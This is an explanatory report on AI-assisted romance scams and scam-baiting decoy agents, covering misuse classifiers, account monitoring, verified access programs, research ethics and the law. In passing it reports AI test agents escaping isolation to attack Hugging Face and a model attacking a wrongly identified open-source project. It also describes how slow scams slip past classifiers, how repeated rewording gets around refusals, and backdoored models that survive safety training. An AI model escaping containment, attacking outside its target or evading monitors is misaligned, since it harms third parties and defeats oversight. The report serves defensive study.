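A misuse classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs, and blocks or flags forbidden use. In their second test, Gressel and colleagues tried three such classifiers that companies offer to developers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 250 dialogues of each type. The romance scams each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before anybody asked for money. Three experts on these scams checked a random 40 percent of them. The researchers counted a whole dialogue as flagged if a classifier flagged any message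 in it.

| Type of dialogue | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Flagged by Moderation API (OpenAI) | Flagged by Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance dialogues and found that every flag behind the 18.8 percent was a mistake. In one, OpenAI's filter had classed an affectionate remark about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. The romance dialogues were also so long that even rare errors could produce that percentage. With 280 turns in a dialogue, about one false alarm per 1,300 messages is enough.

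OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly look for abusive language, so their failure to catch fraud is unsurprising. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams but failed on romance scams. A tax scammer threatens the target and demands payment at once, so a single message can reveal the scam. A romance scammer asks how the target slept, and the next day asks about work. A real friend might send the same messages. Senior staff take over to get the money, so a model used for the earlier chat may never process an incriminating message.

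The test covered only filters for outside developers, so it doesn't show how well the companies' own internal monitoring works. But the strongest internal filters seem to target other dangers. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes the layers around OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer for a further check. Another quickly flags material about hacking or biology, and a second model then decides whether to block it.

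OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Scams and impersonation are not a separate category. Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for Mythos.

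These priorities are reasonable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But a filter's success at blocking hacking requests is not evidence that it would detect a romance scam.

The filters aren't perfect even in their own area. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic updated one after somebody reported a way around it, and that the new version blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks. Filters also do nothing when they are off, as they were in the UK test where Mythos 5 invented two software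 users.

### Watching the account

AI companies can spot misuse more easily by looking at a whole account than at a single message. One flirtatious reply is no reason for concern, but an account that writes as a dozen different young women and translates every answer into Chinese is suspicious. The ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI traced to Cambodia roughly fit this description. Account records also show when somebody keeps rewording a request after a refusal. In 2025, Anthropic said it had blocked hackers who used repeated prompts to try to get around its safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025).

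Banning an account stops its owner only until they get another one. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning and forbids automated account creation, but it has to detect violations to enforce these rules. Asking for identity documents helps a little, but scam compounds already buy other people's identities to set up dating and social media profiles, at about $70 to $100 each, as Gressel and colleagues learned from insiders. That is a small expense for a scam that often takes tens of thousands of dollars from one victim.

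Criminals can also use an honest customer's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved stolen business logins, which are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for unusual behavior.

Such monitoring conflicts with privacy. Anthropic was already keeping consumers' conversations for safety purposes, but many businesses had agreements under which it kept none of their data. In June 2026 it began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, as its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the company wanted to catch attacks spread over several requests and reduce false alarms, and that it promised not to train models on the data.

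In September Anthropic changed course and announced a system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. Eligible customers could go back to zero retention until the system was ready. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic claims that the system protects privacy as well as zero retention does and still lets the company police misuse. The system gives customers more control over their data, but software still has to examine their conversations to find misuse, so customers who don't want their messages analyzed don't get quite what they had before.

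Thirty days of records would have covered all of Jason's conversation with the beautician, but not the longest CHATTERBOX conversation. A 30-day limit may matter less for an agent than for a person using a chatbot, because an agent has to send the model its persona and a summary of earlier events along with new messages. A monitor can therefore find a good deal of information about the previous month in the latest request.

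### When a decoy and a scam send the same request

A scammer replying to a possible victim and someone running a decoy to reply to a scammer can send a model the same request, word for word. For example, both might ask it to write as a 58-year-old widowed nurse and answer a stranger who has just said good morning.

A better filter can't solve this. If decoy operators and scammers are equally likely to send a request, then by Bayes' rule the request doesn't change the odds between them. The company can rely only on what it already knew, such as how common each kind of customer is. If scammers outnumber decoy operators by a hundred to one, blocking the request would usually be right, but it would also stop every decoy, along with many novelists and game designers.

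Reading the whole conversation helps. Gressel and colleagues propose looking for patterns over time, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. A monitor that looked only for that pattern would also flag CHATTERBOX, because the scammer's half of the conversation follows it exactly. The monitor would also have to check who brings up money, which would be the model in a scam but was the stranger in Jason's case.

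That difference may appear only after weeks, or never if a person takes over for the last stage. Some decoys also behave more like scammers. Anansi, for example, writes first and asks where to send cryptocurrency. A good detector should also have flagged Gressel's own agent, even though its experiment was approved.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a company's models take part in a million long, friendly conversations, of which 100 are scams. A detector that catches 90 percent of scams and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would flag 90 scams and about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be correct. Somebody would have to read thousands of private conversations, many of them from lonely people or shy people who wanted help replying to a date. Combining the detector with account records would make the list much shorter, and banning anyone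 based on the detector alone would be unwise.

### Asking who the customer is

When a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a company can look at who sent it. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI argues cyber tools are inherently dual-use and access should depend on the user. In April, the company began opening its program to thousands of verified professionals and hundreds of teams, with a less restricted model for those at the highest levels. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits members from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

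Anthropic has a similar program. An earlier guide, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, divided risky requests into two groups, and the filters blocked both. The first was work that almost always serves attackers, such as writing ransomware, and ordinary applicants couldn't have that block lifted. The second was work with a legitimate defensive use, such as exploiting a known flaw, which verified defenders could apply to have allowed. The *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, now has three levels.

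| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | None |

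Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must supply registration details and meet security requirements that get stricter at higher levels. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data, and people may review what the automated checks flag. Using the program for customers requires separate approval.

Getting approval is mostly paperwork for an established security firm. It is harder on independent researchers, who can apply only for the lowest level, and on anyone in an emergency. Graham Helton, a security practitioner, describes a typical case in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Claude's safeguards blocked Helton's work, and approval came a few days after the application. That delay is tolerable for a research project but long during a break-in. Anthropic warns that its filters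 may still block some permitted work after approval.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden its safeguards place on all users. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it reports that the model's safeguards cover the same risky exchanges as its predecessor's but allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Verification suits dual-use hacking requests, because a company can block them by default and lift the block for people it has checked, but it doesn't suit personas. Gressel's tests suggest that a scammer who wants friendly conversation may not be blocked at all, and so wouldn't need verification. Someone building decoys gains little from verification, because none of the three levels mentions decoys or personas. Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the rule against passing for human still applies. The scheme would help with impersonation only if companies first made models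 admit to being AIs by default, then let verified defenders apply for an exception.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards depend on the company running the model itself. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that people can run it on their own machines. The developer then can't see requests, close accounts or require a filter. Anyone can add a filter such as Llama Guard, but a scammer won't. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but users can weaken or remove it, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that criminals can use such altered models.

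These models can be useful to a scammer even if they aren't the best available. The German phishing trial got clicks with small models that ran on a single graphics card. Researchers also benefit from running models on their own hardware, because they can operate a decoy without an AI company's permission and keep the conversations private.

Company safeguards still matter, because the scam compounds in the interviews used ChatGPT even though downloadable models existed. A commercial service saves them the trouble of running a model themselves. If OpenAI and its competitors became much better at spotting scams, some groups would switch to running their own models and others would probably get less done.

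Messaging services and banks can act against a scammer, whichever model the scammer uses, because the scammer still needs an account to send messages from and somewhere to receive the money.

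## How do researchers limit the misuse of the deceptive agents they build?

Researchers mostly limit misuse by controlling their own experiments. The SANDMAN and CHATTERBOX teams set rules about whom their agents may deceive and when a person has to step in. Those rules protect people the experiment might reach, but they don't bind anyone who copies the design. The risk from copies depends on what researchers publish and who gets it, and few have done much about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) audited 54 papers on AI agents that break into computers. Of those papers, 57 percent acknowledged the danger of misuse, but only 15 percent reported a concrete step against it.

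### Does an intruder have a right to the truth?

Newsham and colleagues defend SANDMAN by appealing to "rightful deception," the idea that an intruder has no legitimate claim to the truth. Most people already accept this reasoning for honeypots, and few would object to lying to a burglar.

The argument applies only if the person being fooled is an intruder. But SANDMAN's simulated clerk can fool anyone who looks at its computer, who might be an IT technician or an employee who signed in to the wrong machine. Neither has done anything to justify being deceived. The harm would usually be small, such as an hour spent trying to reach a clerk who doesn't exist.

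The rule that SANDMAN should run only in isolated environments helps protect honest colleagues from being deceived, because they have little reason to be in one. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the paper's proposal to simulate a whole organization, since the better the decoys blend into a company's network, the more likely honest staff are to run into them. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's test agents got out and attacked Hugging Face.

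Newsham and colleagues warn companies against using SANDMAN as a "virtual employee" until there is more research on AI in the workplace. The software can already open Word and type a report, so a company might be tempted to give it real reports to write. If it then made an expensive mistake, it would be unclear who was responsible.

In their ethics statement, they also acknowledge that such agents could worsen misinformation and tailored persuasion, or act outside their intended scope. They mention "safety constraints" for agents that act out of scope, but don't say what these are. They offer no remedy for misinformation, and the principle of "rightful deception" can't provide one, because it may justify lying to a particular intruder but not to the innocent people a scammer could target with a copy of the design.

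### When the scammer is also a victim

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that syndicates have trafficked thousands of people into scam work. These people have a better claim to being treated honestly than a burglar does, because it is hard to argue that someone who types a script under threat has lost the right to the truth through "unethical intent."

Spokoyny and colleagues, who built the simulated scam victim CHATTERBOX, concede that they deceive scammers who never agreed to take part in a study. They argue that the public benefits a great deal from understanding these scams, while the scammers lose little. The team doesn't try to identify any individual by name, address or phone number, so the study shouldn't lead directly to anyone's arrest or injury.

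This defense can also cover trafficked workers if the harm to them is small, but it may not always be. A worker who spends four weeks on a decoy like Jason brings in no money from that conversation, and a violent employer might punish them for it. The ethics statement doesn't address this possibility, although the paper mentions trafficking elsewhere. The research is probably still justified, because decoys take up time that workers would otherwise spend on real targets.

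### CHATTERBOX's working rules

CHATTERBOX has more detailed rules than SANDMAN because it talks to strangers on real platforms.

| Rule | Harm it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger must write first | Bothering people who never sought contact | Personas still follow accounts that the platform suggests |
| The system stops when the other person stops | Pestering somebody who wrote by mistake or lost interest | An innocent person may keep writing |
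| A person approves the first ten exchanges | Long conversations with innocent people, and unsuitable replies | A slow scam and a real friendship can look alike at first |
| No persona may correspond to a real person | Scammers or others blaming a real person for the persona's messages | Common names always have namesakes |
| The team removes contact details from its transcripts | Exposing the people who wrote | The messages may contain other personal details |
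| An ethics board reviews the study | Researchers being the only judges of their own deception | The board has no control over copies |

Under the approval rule, a reviewer first decides whether to answer a stranger and picks a stock greeting, so the language model doesn't write the opening reply. After the first ten exchanges, the system can answer by itself, but a person has to check the conversation after every ten further messages from the scammer. If a conversation isn't clearly consistent with a scam, the team ends it and has no further contact with that person.

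Spokoyny and colleagues could still mistake an innocent person for a scammer, because romance scammers try to sound like friends. If 1 percent of the 568 accounts they engaged belonged to innocent people, five or six people would have confided in a machine. The team considers such cases rare and the risk of harm minimal. Their protocol has them end the conversation when they judge someone innocent, but it doesn't have them tell the person what happened. Gressel and colleagues told their WhatsApp participants the truth at the end. If Spokoyny's team did the same for someone they had judged innocent and the judgment was wrong, they would lose at most one persona.

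Luo and colleagues make a related demand of simulations that governments use to set policy. They want affected people to be able to contest how officials use a simulation, and they want a record of who made each decision. People whom a decoy deceives by mistake should arguably have the same protections, but they would first have to know that they had been deceived.

To follow the rule about real people, the team gave each persona a common first and last name and a large US city, so anyone who searched for a persona would find many possible matches and no obvious one. The university's ethics board approved the whole plan, including the deception, and waived the usual requirement for informed consent.

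These safeguards don't restrain someone who copies the agent. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that human approval is a safety measure rather than a security measure. It helps a well-meaning operator avoid accidents, but a malicious operator can approve everything. The other rules have the same weakness, since a scammer doesn't answer to an ethics board and has every reason to message people first.

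### Grading research by what it could enable

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose that deception research be handled the way biologists handle dangerous microbes. Biologists choose precautions for a virus based on what it can do to people, even if they only want to make a vaccine. Starace et al. argue that a review board can consider a researcher's intentions, but those intentions don't limit how others use a method once it is published.

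One review scheme covers systems that intentionally get somebody to accept something false, while not acting as if it were true themselves. This includes misleading people with true statements. Reviewers imagine that somebody misuses the research and score it from 1 to 4 on five questions: how many basic ethical principles the misuse would violate, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect, and whether it would fall on people who are less able to protect themselves. The highest score sets the level of safeguards, and each level includes the safeguards of the ones below.

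| Level | An example from the paper | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program that bluffs at Liar's Poker | Ethics approval and documentation |
| 2 | Cicero, Meta's negotiating agent for the board game Diplomacy | Restricted code storage with access logs, and less implementation detail in publications |
| 3 | A model with hidden behavior that survives safety training | Detection methods, automatic shutdown and outside review before publication |
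| 4 | An AI lobbyist that hides a company's benefit in amendments to real bills | Vetted staff, notice to a government body, an independent security audit and redacted publication |

Taking the highest score keeps lower scores from hiding a serious danger. In one graded study, researchers trained a coding assistant to supply insecure code without telling the user. The study scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2, an average of 2, but the scheme puts it at level 3 because the system violates several ethical principles and exists only to do undetected harm.

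The grading leaves a lot to judgment. To test it, Starace and colleagues graded eight published studies and their own project, a game character that profiles players and misleads them. They put their project at level 2 because the software is closely tied to its game. Yet they write in the same assessment that the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context," and a directly transferable, scalable method is supposed to be level 3. The researchers acknowledge that they need independent graders and that adoption would be voluntary.

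They don't grade any decoy that imitates an employee or scam victim, but CHATTERBOX would probably score at least 3. It works on real people, and a version turned on the public could cost lonely people savings they never recover. Level 4 is harder to apply because its description includes mechanisms "designed or optimized to evade detection." Read literally, that covers every decoy, since decoys are useless if everyone recognizes them. SANDMAN's designers would then have to notify a government body before simulating a clerk's schedule.

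The requirement to develop detection methods also creates a problem for decoys. Publishing a detector for most deceptive software helps the people the software might deceive. A published detector for agents like CHATTERBOX would help messaging services catch scam agents, but scammers could also use it to spot decoys. Researchers could avoid this by giving the detector to the services privately. CHATTERBOX already helps a little in another way, because its transcripts can train software to recognize how scammers behave.

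### A model trained to sound less like an assistant

Even research unrelated to decoys can help an impersonator. OdysSim, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, trains models to simulate human behavior, for example by playing customers to test a service agent. Ordinary chat models do this poorly because their training makes them wordy and agreeable, a problem CHATTERBOX's designers also encountered.

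In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. The finished model is small, with 8 billion parameters, but it writes shorter messages with fewer stock phrases. In a test with simulated customers, it scored 93.2 for reacting to the service agent as people do, while real people scored 93.5. It did worse than the best commercial models at working out what other people know or believe. These tests measure resemblance to human behavior, so they don't show whether anyone would mistake the model for a person over a week of conversation.

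The project's ethics statement lists the main dangers, including impersonation of real people, manipulative dialogue at scale, and fake participants in studies of humans. In response, the team filtered personal information out of the training data, chose a research-oriented license, and asked users to label the models' output as synthetic. It also released the data, the training methods, and the finished models.

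The license and the labeling request work only if users respect them. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), which concerns a collection of 1,554 test prompts, states that no license can anticipate every use and asks users to act in good faith. A license may prevent careless use of a model by a company or university, but it is unlikely to stop someone who is already committing fraud.

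OdysSim could add more risk than either decoy paper because it supplies a finished model that people can run without an AI company monitoring how they use it. But the added risk may be small, since an ordinary commercial model was convincing enough for the WhatsApp experiment.

### How much should researchers publish?

Security researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about how to publish flaws and tools. Supporters of full disclosure publish them openly so that defenders have to act, while supporters of responsible disclosure first tell the affected company privately and give it time to fix the problem. Responsible disclosure is hard to apply to a decoy design because no software update can stop people from trusting a friendly stranger.

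The best reason to publish details is that outsiders can check the work. Newsham and colleagues published the average length and frequency of every task for all ten of SANDMAN's personalities, so readers can check how well the personalities worked. Those tables are of almost no use to a scammer. Other details are useful to both scammers and defenders. For example, the advice to tell the model a persona's local time could help both groups avoid the same failures.

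Publication can also help scammers recognize decoys. A scammer who reads that CHATTERBOX can't make video calls can test a suspected decoy by asking for one. This kind of knowledge may not ruin a defense, since the traps that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues built worked almost as well on an agent that had excerpts from their paper. But those were technical traps, and a scammer can ask a persona for a video call much more easily than an agent can check every file.

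A paper describing a decoy probably adds little marginal risk. No investigator has documented criminals copying such a paper, and the WhatsApp team apparently built a similar agent without one. This evidence is indirect, and a less skilled criminal might still benefit from a paper.

Working code is a bigger concern than personas, as became clear in 2026, when attackers took over an open-source hacking agent. Details of how a team keeps its fake accounts open might also help a scammer more than any persona would, and outside researchers don't need them to judge whether a decoy is convincing.

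A release that contains only public material gives little reason for alarm, but it may still help attackers by saving them the work of collecting and checking that material. Researchers sometimes argue that such a release adds no risk. *A Validated Prompt Bank* notes that its prompts all came from earlier collections.

Current practice seems to depend more on habit than on any such calculation. In the audit by Happe and Cito, 39 percent of the papers released code, another 11 percent printed the attack prompts, and 43 percent didn't say what happened to the software. Only 7 percent withheld code or restricted access for security reasons, although 91 percent described how they kept the experiment under control. The audit covers hacking agents, so its percentages don't apply to decoys, but SANDMAN and CHATTERBOX show a similar imbalance.

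Six major security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that neglect ethics. For 2026, USENIX Security requires authors to list their safeguards or state which risks they have left open. Other requirements are less strict. For example, the standard checklist included in *KaliBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models use hacking tools, covers safeguards for risky releases but requires only a "best faith effort."

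### Withholding code, staged release and vetted access

Researchers can publish their findings and withhold the code. They lose little by doing this, but other defenders then have to rebuild the system before they can test it. Competent criminals can rebuild it too, so withholding code mainly stops people who lack the skill to do so. Releasing only the finished program, without its source code, offers less protection than it used to because language models can help reconstruct the source. Researchers also have to decide what to withhold before they release anything, since taking down the hacking agent's code did little to stop its spread.

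In a staged release, researchers give the details to messaging services and banks before publishing them. Suppose a service needs three months to build a detector, and criminals would need six months to develop a similar agent themselves. If researchers published everything today, criminals could use the design for up to three months before the detector was ready, so a three-month head start for the service would close the gap. Waiting longer than six months would gain almost nothing and would keep the design from other defenders. Nobody knows the real numbers for decoys, but even rough estimates would help researchers choose a delay.

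Vetted access, like the AI companies' programs for verified defenders, suits tools that could do serious harm. Happe and colleagues note that Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model after reporting that the model could find thousands of unknown software flaws. A university lab has fewer people than an AI company to check applicants, and one careless recipient can leak the code.

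Developers have more control over misuse if they run the agent themselves and give approved users accounts instead of copies. Users with a copy can remove the safeguards, but developers who host the system can keep the human checks in place and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. CHATTERBOX would suit this arrangement because its conversations already pass through a review interface. Its language model was cheap to run, but hosting it would also mean paying reviewers.

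## What does the law say about software that passes for a person?

No general law in the EU, the UK or the US forbids software from passing for a person. The EU comes closest, with a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Most other rules depend on what the operator wants from the deception, so they treat decoys and scams very differently.

In an invented example, a bank in Dublin builds Ruth, software that poses as a widowed 58-year-old nurse, to answer scammers and record where they want money sent. A former employee then copies the persona and uses it to befriend retired people in Ireland, England and California and sell them shares in a company that doesn't exist.

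### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

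A separate duty requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a package of amendments gave generative systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. That deadline has now passed, so a scammer who knows how to check a selfie for the mark could expose the Ruth persona without asking any questions.

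Building Ruth for its own use doesn't exempt the bank from Article 50(1). Under the definition quoted in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider can be any organization that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, and the Act counts "own use" as putting into service. The article also doesn't exclude scammers from the people it covers, and Ruth is designed so that it isn't obvious they are dealing with an AI.

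An exception covers systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences," with safeguards for third parties. A police force with legal powers to work undercover fits this fairly well. The blog post *Concerning Law Enforcement Exemptions in Draft AI Act Transparency Guidelines* quotes a draft of the Commission's guidance that gave an "AI-undercover agent" as an example and did not limit the exception to law enforcement authorities.

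As a private firm, the bank still needs a law that authorizes its system, and a general duty to watch for fraud doesn't obviously authorize it to run a fake customer. The European Commission also wants regulators to read one of the Article 50 exceptions narrowly because that exception deprives people of transparency, and the same reasoning would apply here. The guidelines can't settle the matter. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated July 20, they become applicable only on formal adoption in all the EU's languages, and courts make the final decision on what the Act means.

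On a cautious reading, therefore, the bank breaches Article 50(1) whenever Ruth fools a scammer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most organizations. A regulator seems unlikely to punish a bank for lying to a scammer, but the bank's own lawyers might well stop the project. The bank could ask the police to run Ruth instead, or a national parliament could pass a law authorizing such decoys.

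Researchers can avoid the Act's requirements more easily, because Article 2(6) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A European university could probably run something like CHATTERBOX under this exemption, but would lose it if it started selling the service to banks. SANDMAN's clerk probably falls outside Article 50(1) because its designers didn't intend it to talk to anyone.

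The former employee also breaches the disclosure duty, at least with the targets in Ireland, and probably Article 5 of the Act, which is a more serious rule. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity only if the operator also means to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote. The law wouldn't apply to the bank's Ruth, which doesn't sell anything or try to influence votes, but it probably would apply to the former employee's Ruth, which sells fake shares.

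The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person." That definition probably excludes the scam workers who had ChatGPT draft their messages but pressed send themselves, even though the effect on the victim is the same.

A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. The law regulates platforms that offer such chatbots, so it probably does not cover a persona that pretends to be an ordinary stranger.

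### Fraud and impersonation

The US wire fraud statute already covers the scam version of Ruth, so its victims don't need a special AI law. The statute applies to schemes to get money or property through false pretenses over interstate or international communications, and carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. It applies no matter who or what composed the lie. If the former employee sets up the scheme, they are still running it even when an agent sends every message.

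Britain's Fraud Act 2006 deals with machines more directly. Under the Act, it is a crime to dishonestly make a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss. This includes representations submitted to a system designed to receive or respond to communications "with or without human intervention." Parliament meant that wording for things like card machines, but it also means a scammer can't escape liability by arguing that only software read the lie.

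The bank's Ruth lies just as much, but the Fraud Act limits "gain" and "loss" to money and other property, and a scammer who wastes a month on Ruth has lost only time. If Ruth talked a scammer into sending $50 to prove good faith, however, the bank would be taking money by deception, and arguing that the scammer started it would be a poor defense.

The Fraud Act also prohibits making or supplying an article, including a computer program, while knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending somebody to use it for fraud. If the former employee sold copies of Ruth to other scammers, each sale could be a crime. Researchers who publish a decoy design face much lower legal risk because they neither designed it for fraud nor intend that use. Basing liability on knowledge and intent is a sensible way to handle dual-use software, but it does not stop a buyer from obtaining the software by lying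 about the purpose.

The US Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, prohibits falsely posing as a government body or a business, or falsely claiming to be connected with one. Under the rule, the FTC can go straight to federal court for refunds and civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation. Befriending somebody as Ruth, an invented private person, doesn't breach the rule, but pretending that her broker works for a real investment firm would. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals, but more than a year later it still hadn't adopted the proposal. It can pursue other deceptive business practices under its general powers, though getting money back for victims is harder that way.

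Computer misuse law covers the unauthorized access that often follows the deception. Suppose a victim tells Ruth a password and the former employee's agent signs in to the victim's email. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" to get access they know is unauthorized. Starting an agent that signs in to the account easily fits that description.

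### Finding somebody to prosecute

A law that covers scam agents is easier to write than to enforce. If the person running Ruth is in a compound in Myanmar, police in California have to work out who that is and then persuade Myanmar's government to hand over the evidence and the suspect. That government may not control the area, or local officials may profit from the compound. Each victim may also have lost too little for any police force to start an international case, even when the combined losses are very large.

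Governments have tried to make cooperation easier. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 commits its members to define computer crimes in similar ways and to help each other obtain evidence. A United Nations convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Neither treaty lets one country's police make arrests in another.

It can be easier to seize a suspect's money than to arrest the suspect. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labor scam compounds, and asked a court to forfeit bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. The US already held the bitcoin, but Chen was not in US custody, and Cambodia sent him to China in January 2026. The payment addresses that decoys collect may therefore be more useful than the names scammers give, which are probably false.

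### How far may a decoy go?

Defenders can put nearly anything on their own network, including a fictitious clerk. The legal trouble starts when they enter someone else's network, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for self-defense or for computers that belong to criminals. If the bank ran Ruth in the US, its legal position would depend on what Ruth did.

| What the decoy does | Likely position under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
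|---|---|
| Saves the messages a scammer sends | Allowed, since the decoy enters nobody else's computer |
| Opens a social media account under a false name | Probably not a crime, though it breaks the platform's rules |
| Registers on a scammer's fake trading site | Probably allowed, if the site lets anybody register |
| Sends a file that reports back when the scammer opens it | Unsettled, and riskier the more the file does on the scammer's computer |
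| Logs in to the scammer's server with a password the scammer let slip | Probably a crime |

The second row is based partly on *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 case about researchers who wanted to create fake profiles to test websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C. held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't a crime under the Act. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, and the platform can still close the accounts.

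Some US lawmakers want to let victims go further. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, reintroduced in 2019, would have let companies enter attackers' computers under certain conditions, but Congress didn't pass it. A 2025 bill would have the president commission private operators to go after scam compounds, as governments once licensed privateers to seize enemy ships.

Retaliating appeals to companies when the police can't reach the attackers. But attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so a company that hits back may damage a hospital's server instead. Agents would make such mistakes more likely. In the UK test, Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project after wrongly linking it to the target.

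Reforms to protect security researchers have made more progress, although they cover different work. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This is a policy rather than a law, so it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was working on a legal defense for researchers who find and report flaws. Portugal adopted an exemption around the same time, but its conditions rule out phishing and social engineering. These measures protect people who look for flaws in software, so they would do little for a researcher running Ruth, which looks for criminals by deceiving them.

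### Who answers when an agent goes too far?

Suppose the bank gives Ruth a web browser and tells it to find out where a scammer banks. Although nobody at the bank wants it to, Ruth guesses a password and gets into an email account, which turns out to belong to one of the scammer's victims.

A criminal case would be difficult. The US Act requires intentional access, the British one requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorized, and prosecutors can't charge a program. They would have to find a person with the necessary state of mind, such as a manager who knew that Ruth had been guessing passwords for weeks and left it running.

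The victim would have a better chance in civil court, where carelessness can be enough. Blaming the software is unlikely to work as a defense there. In a 2024 Canadian case, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. California went further with a law, in effect since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

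The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It will help consumers if a defective agent destroys their property or personal data. It probably won't help someone who loses savings to a scam, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

California is testing how far a developer's responsibility extends. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards during such experiments and missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks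 before the attack.

The complaint relies on two laws, neither of which requires OpenAI to have wanted the attack. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the practices, as well as the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law.

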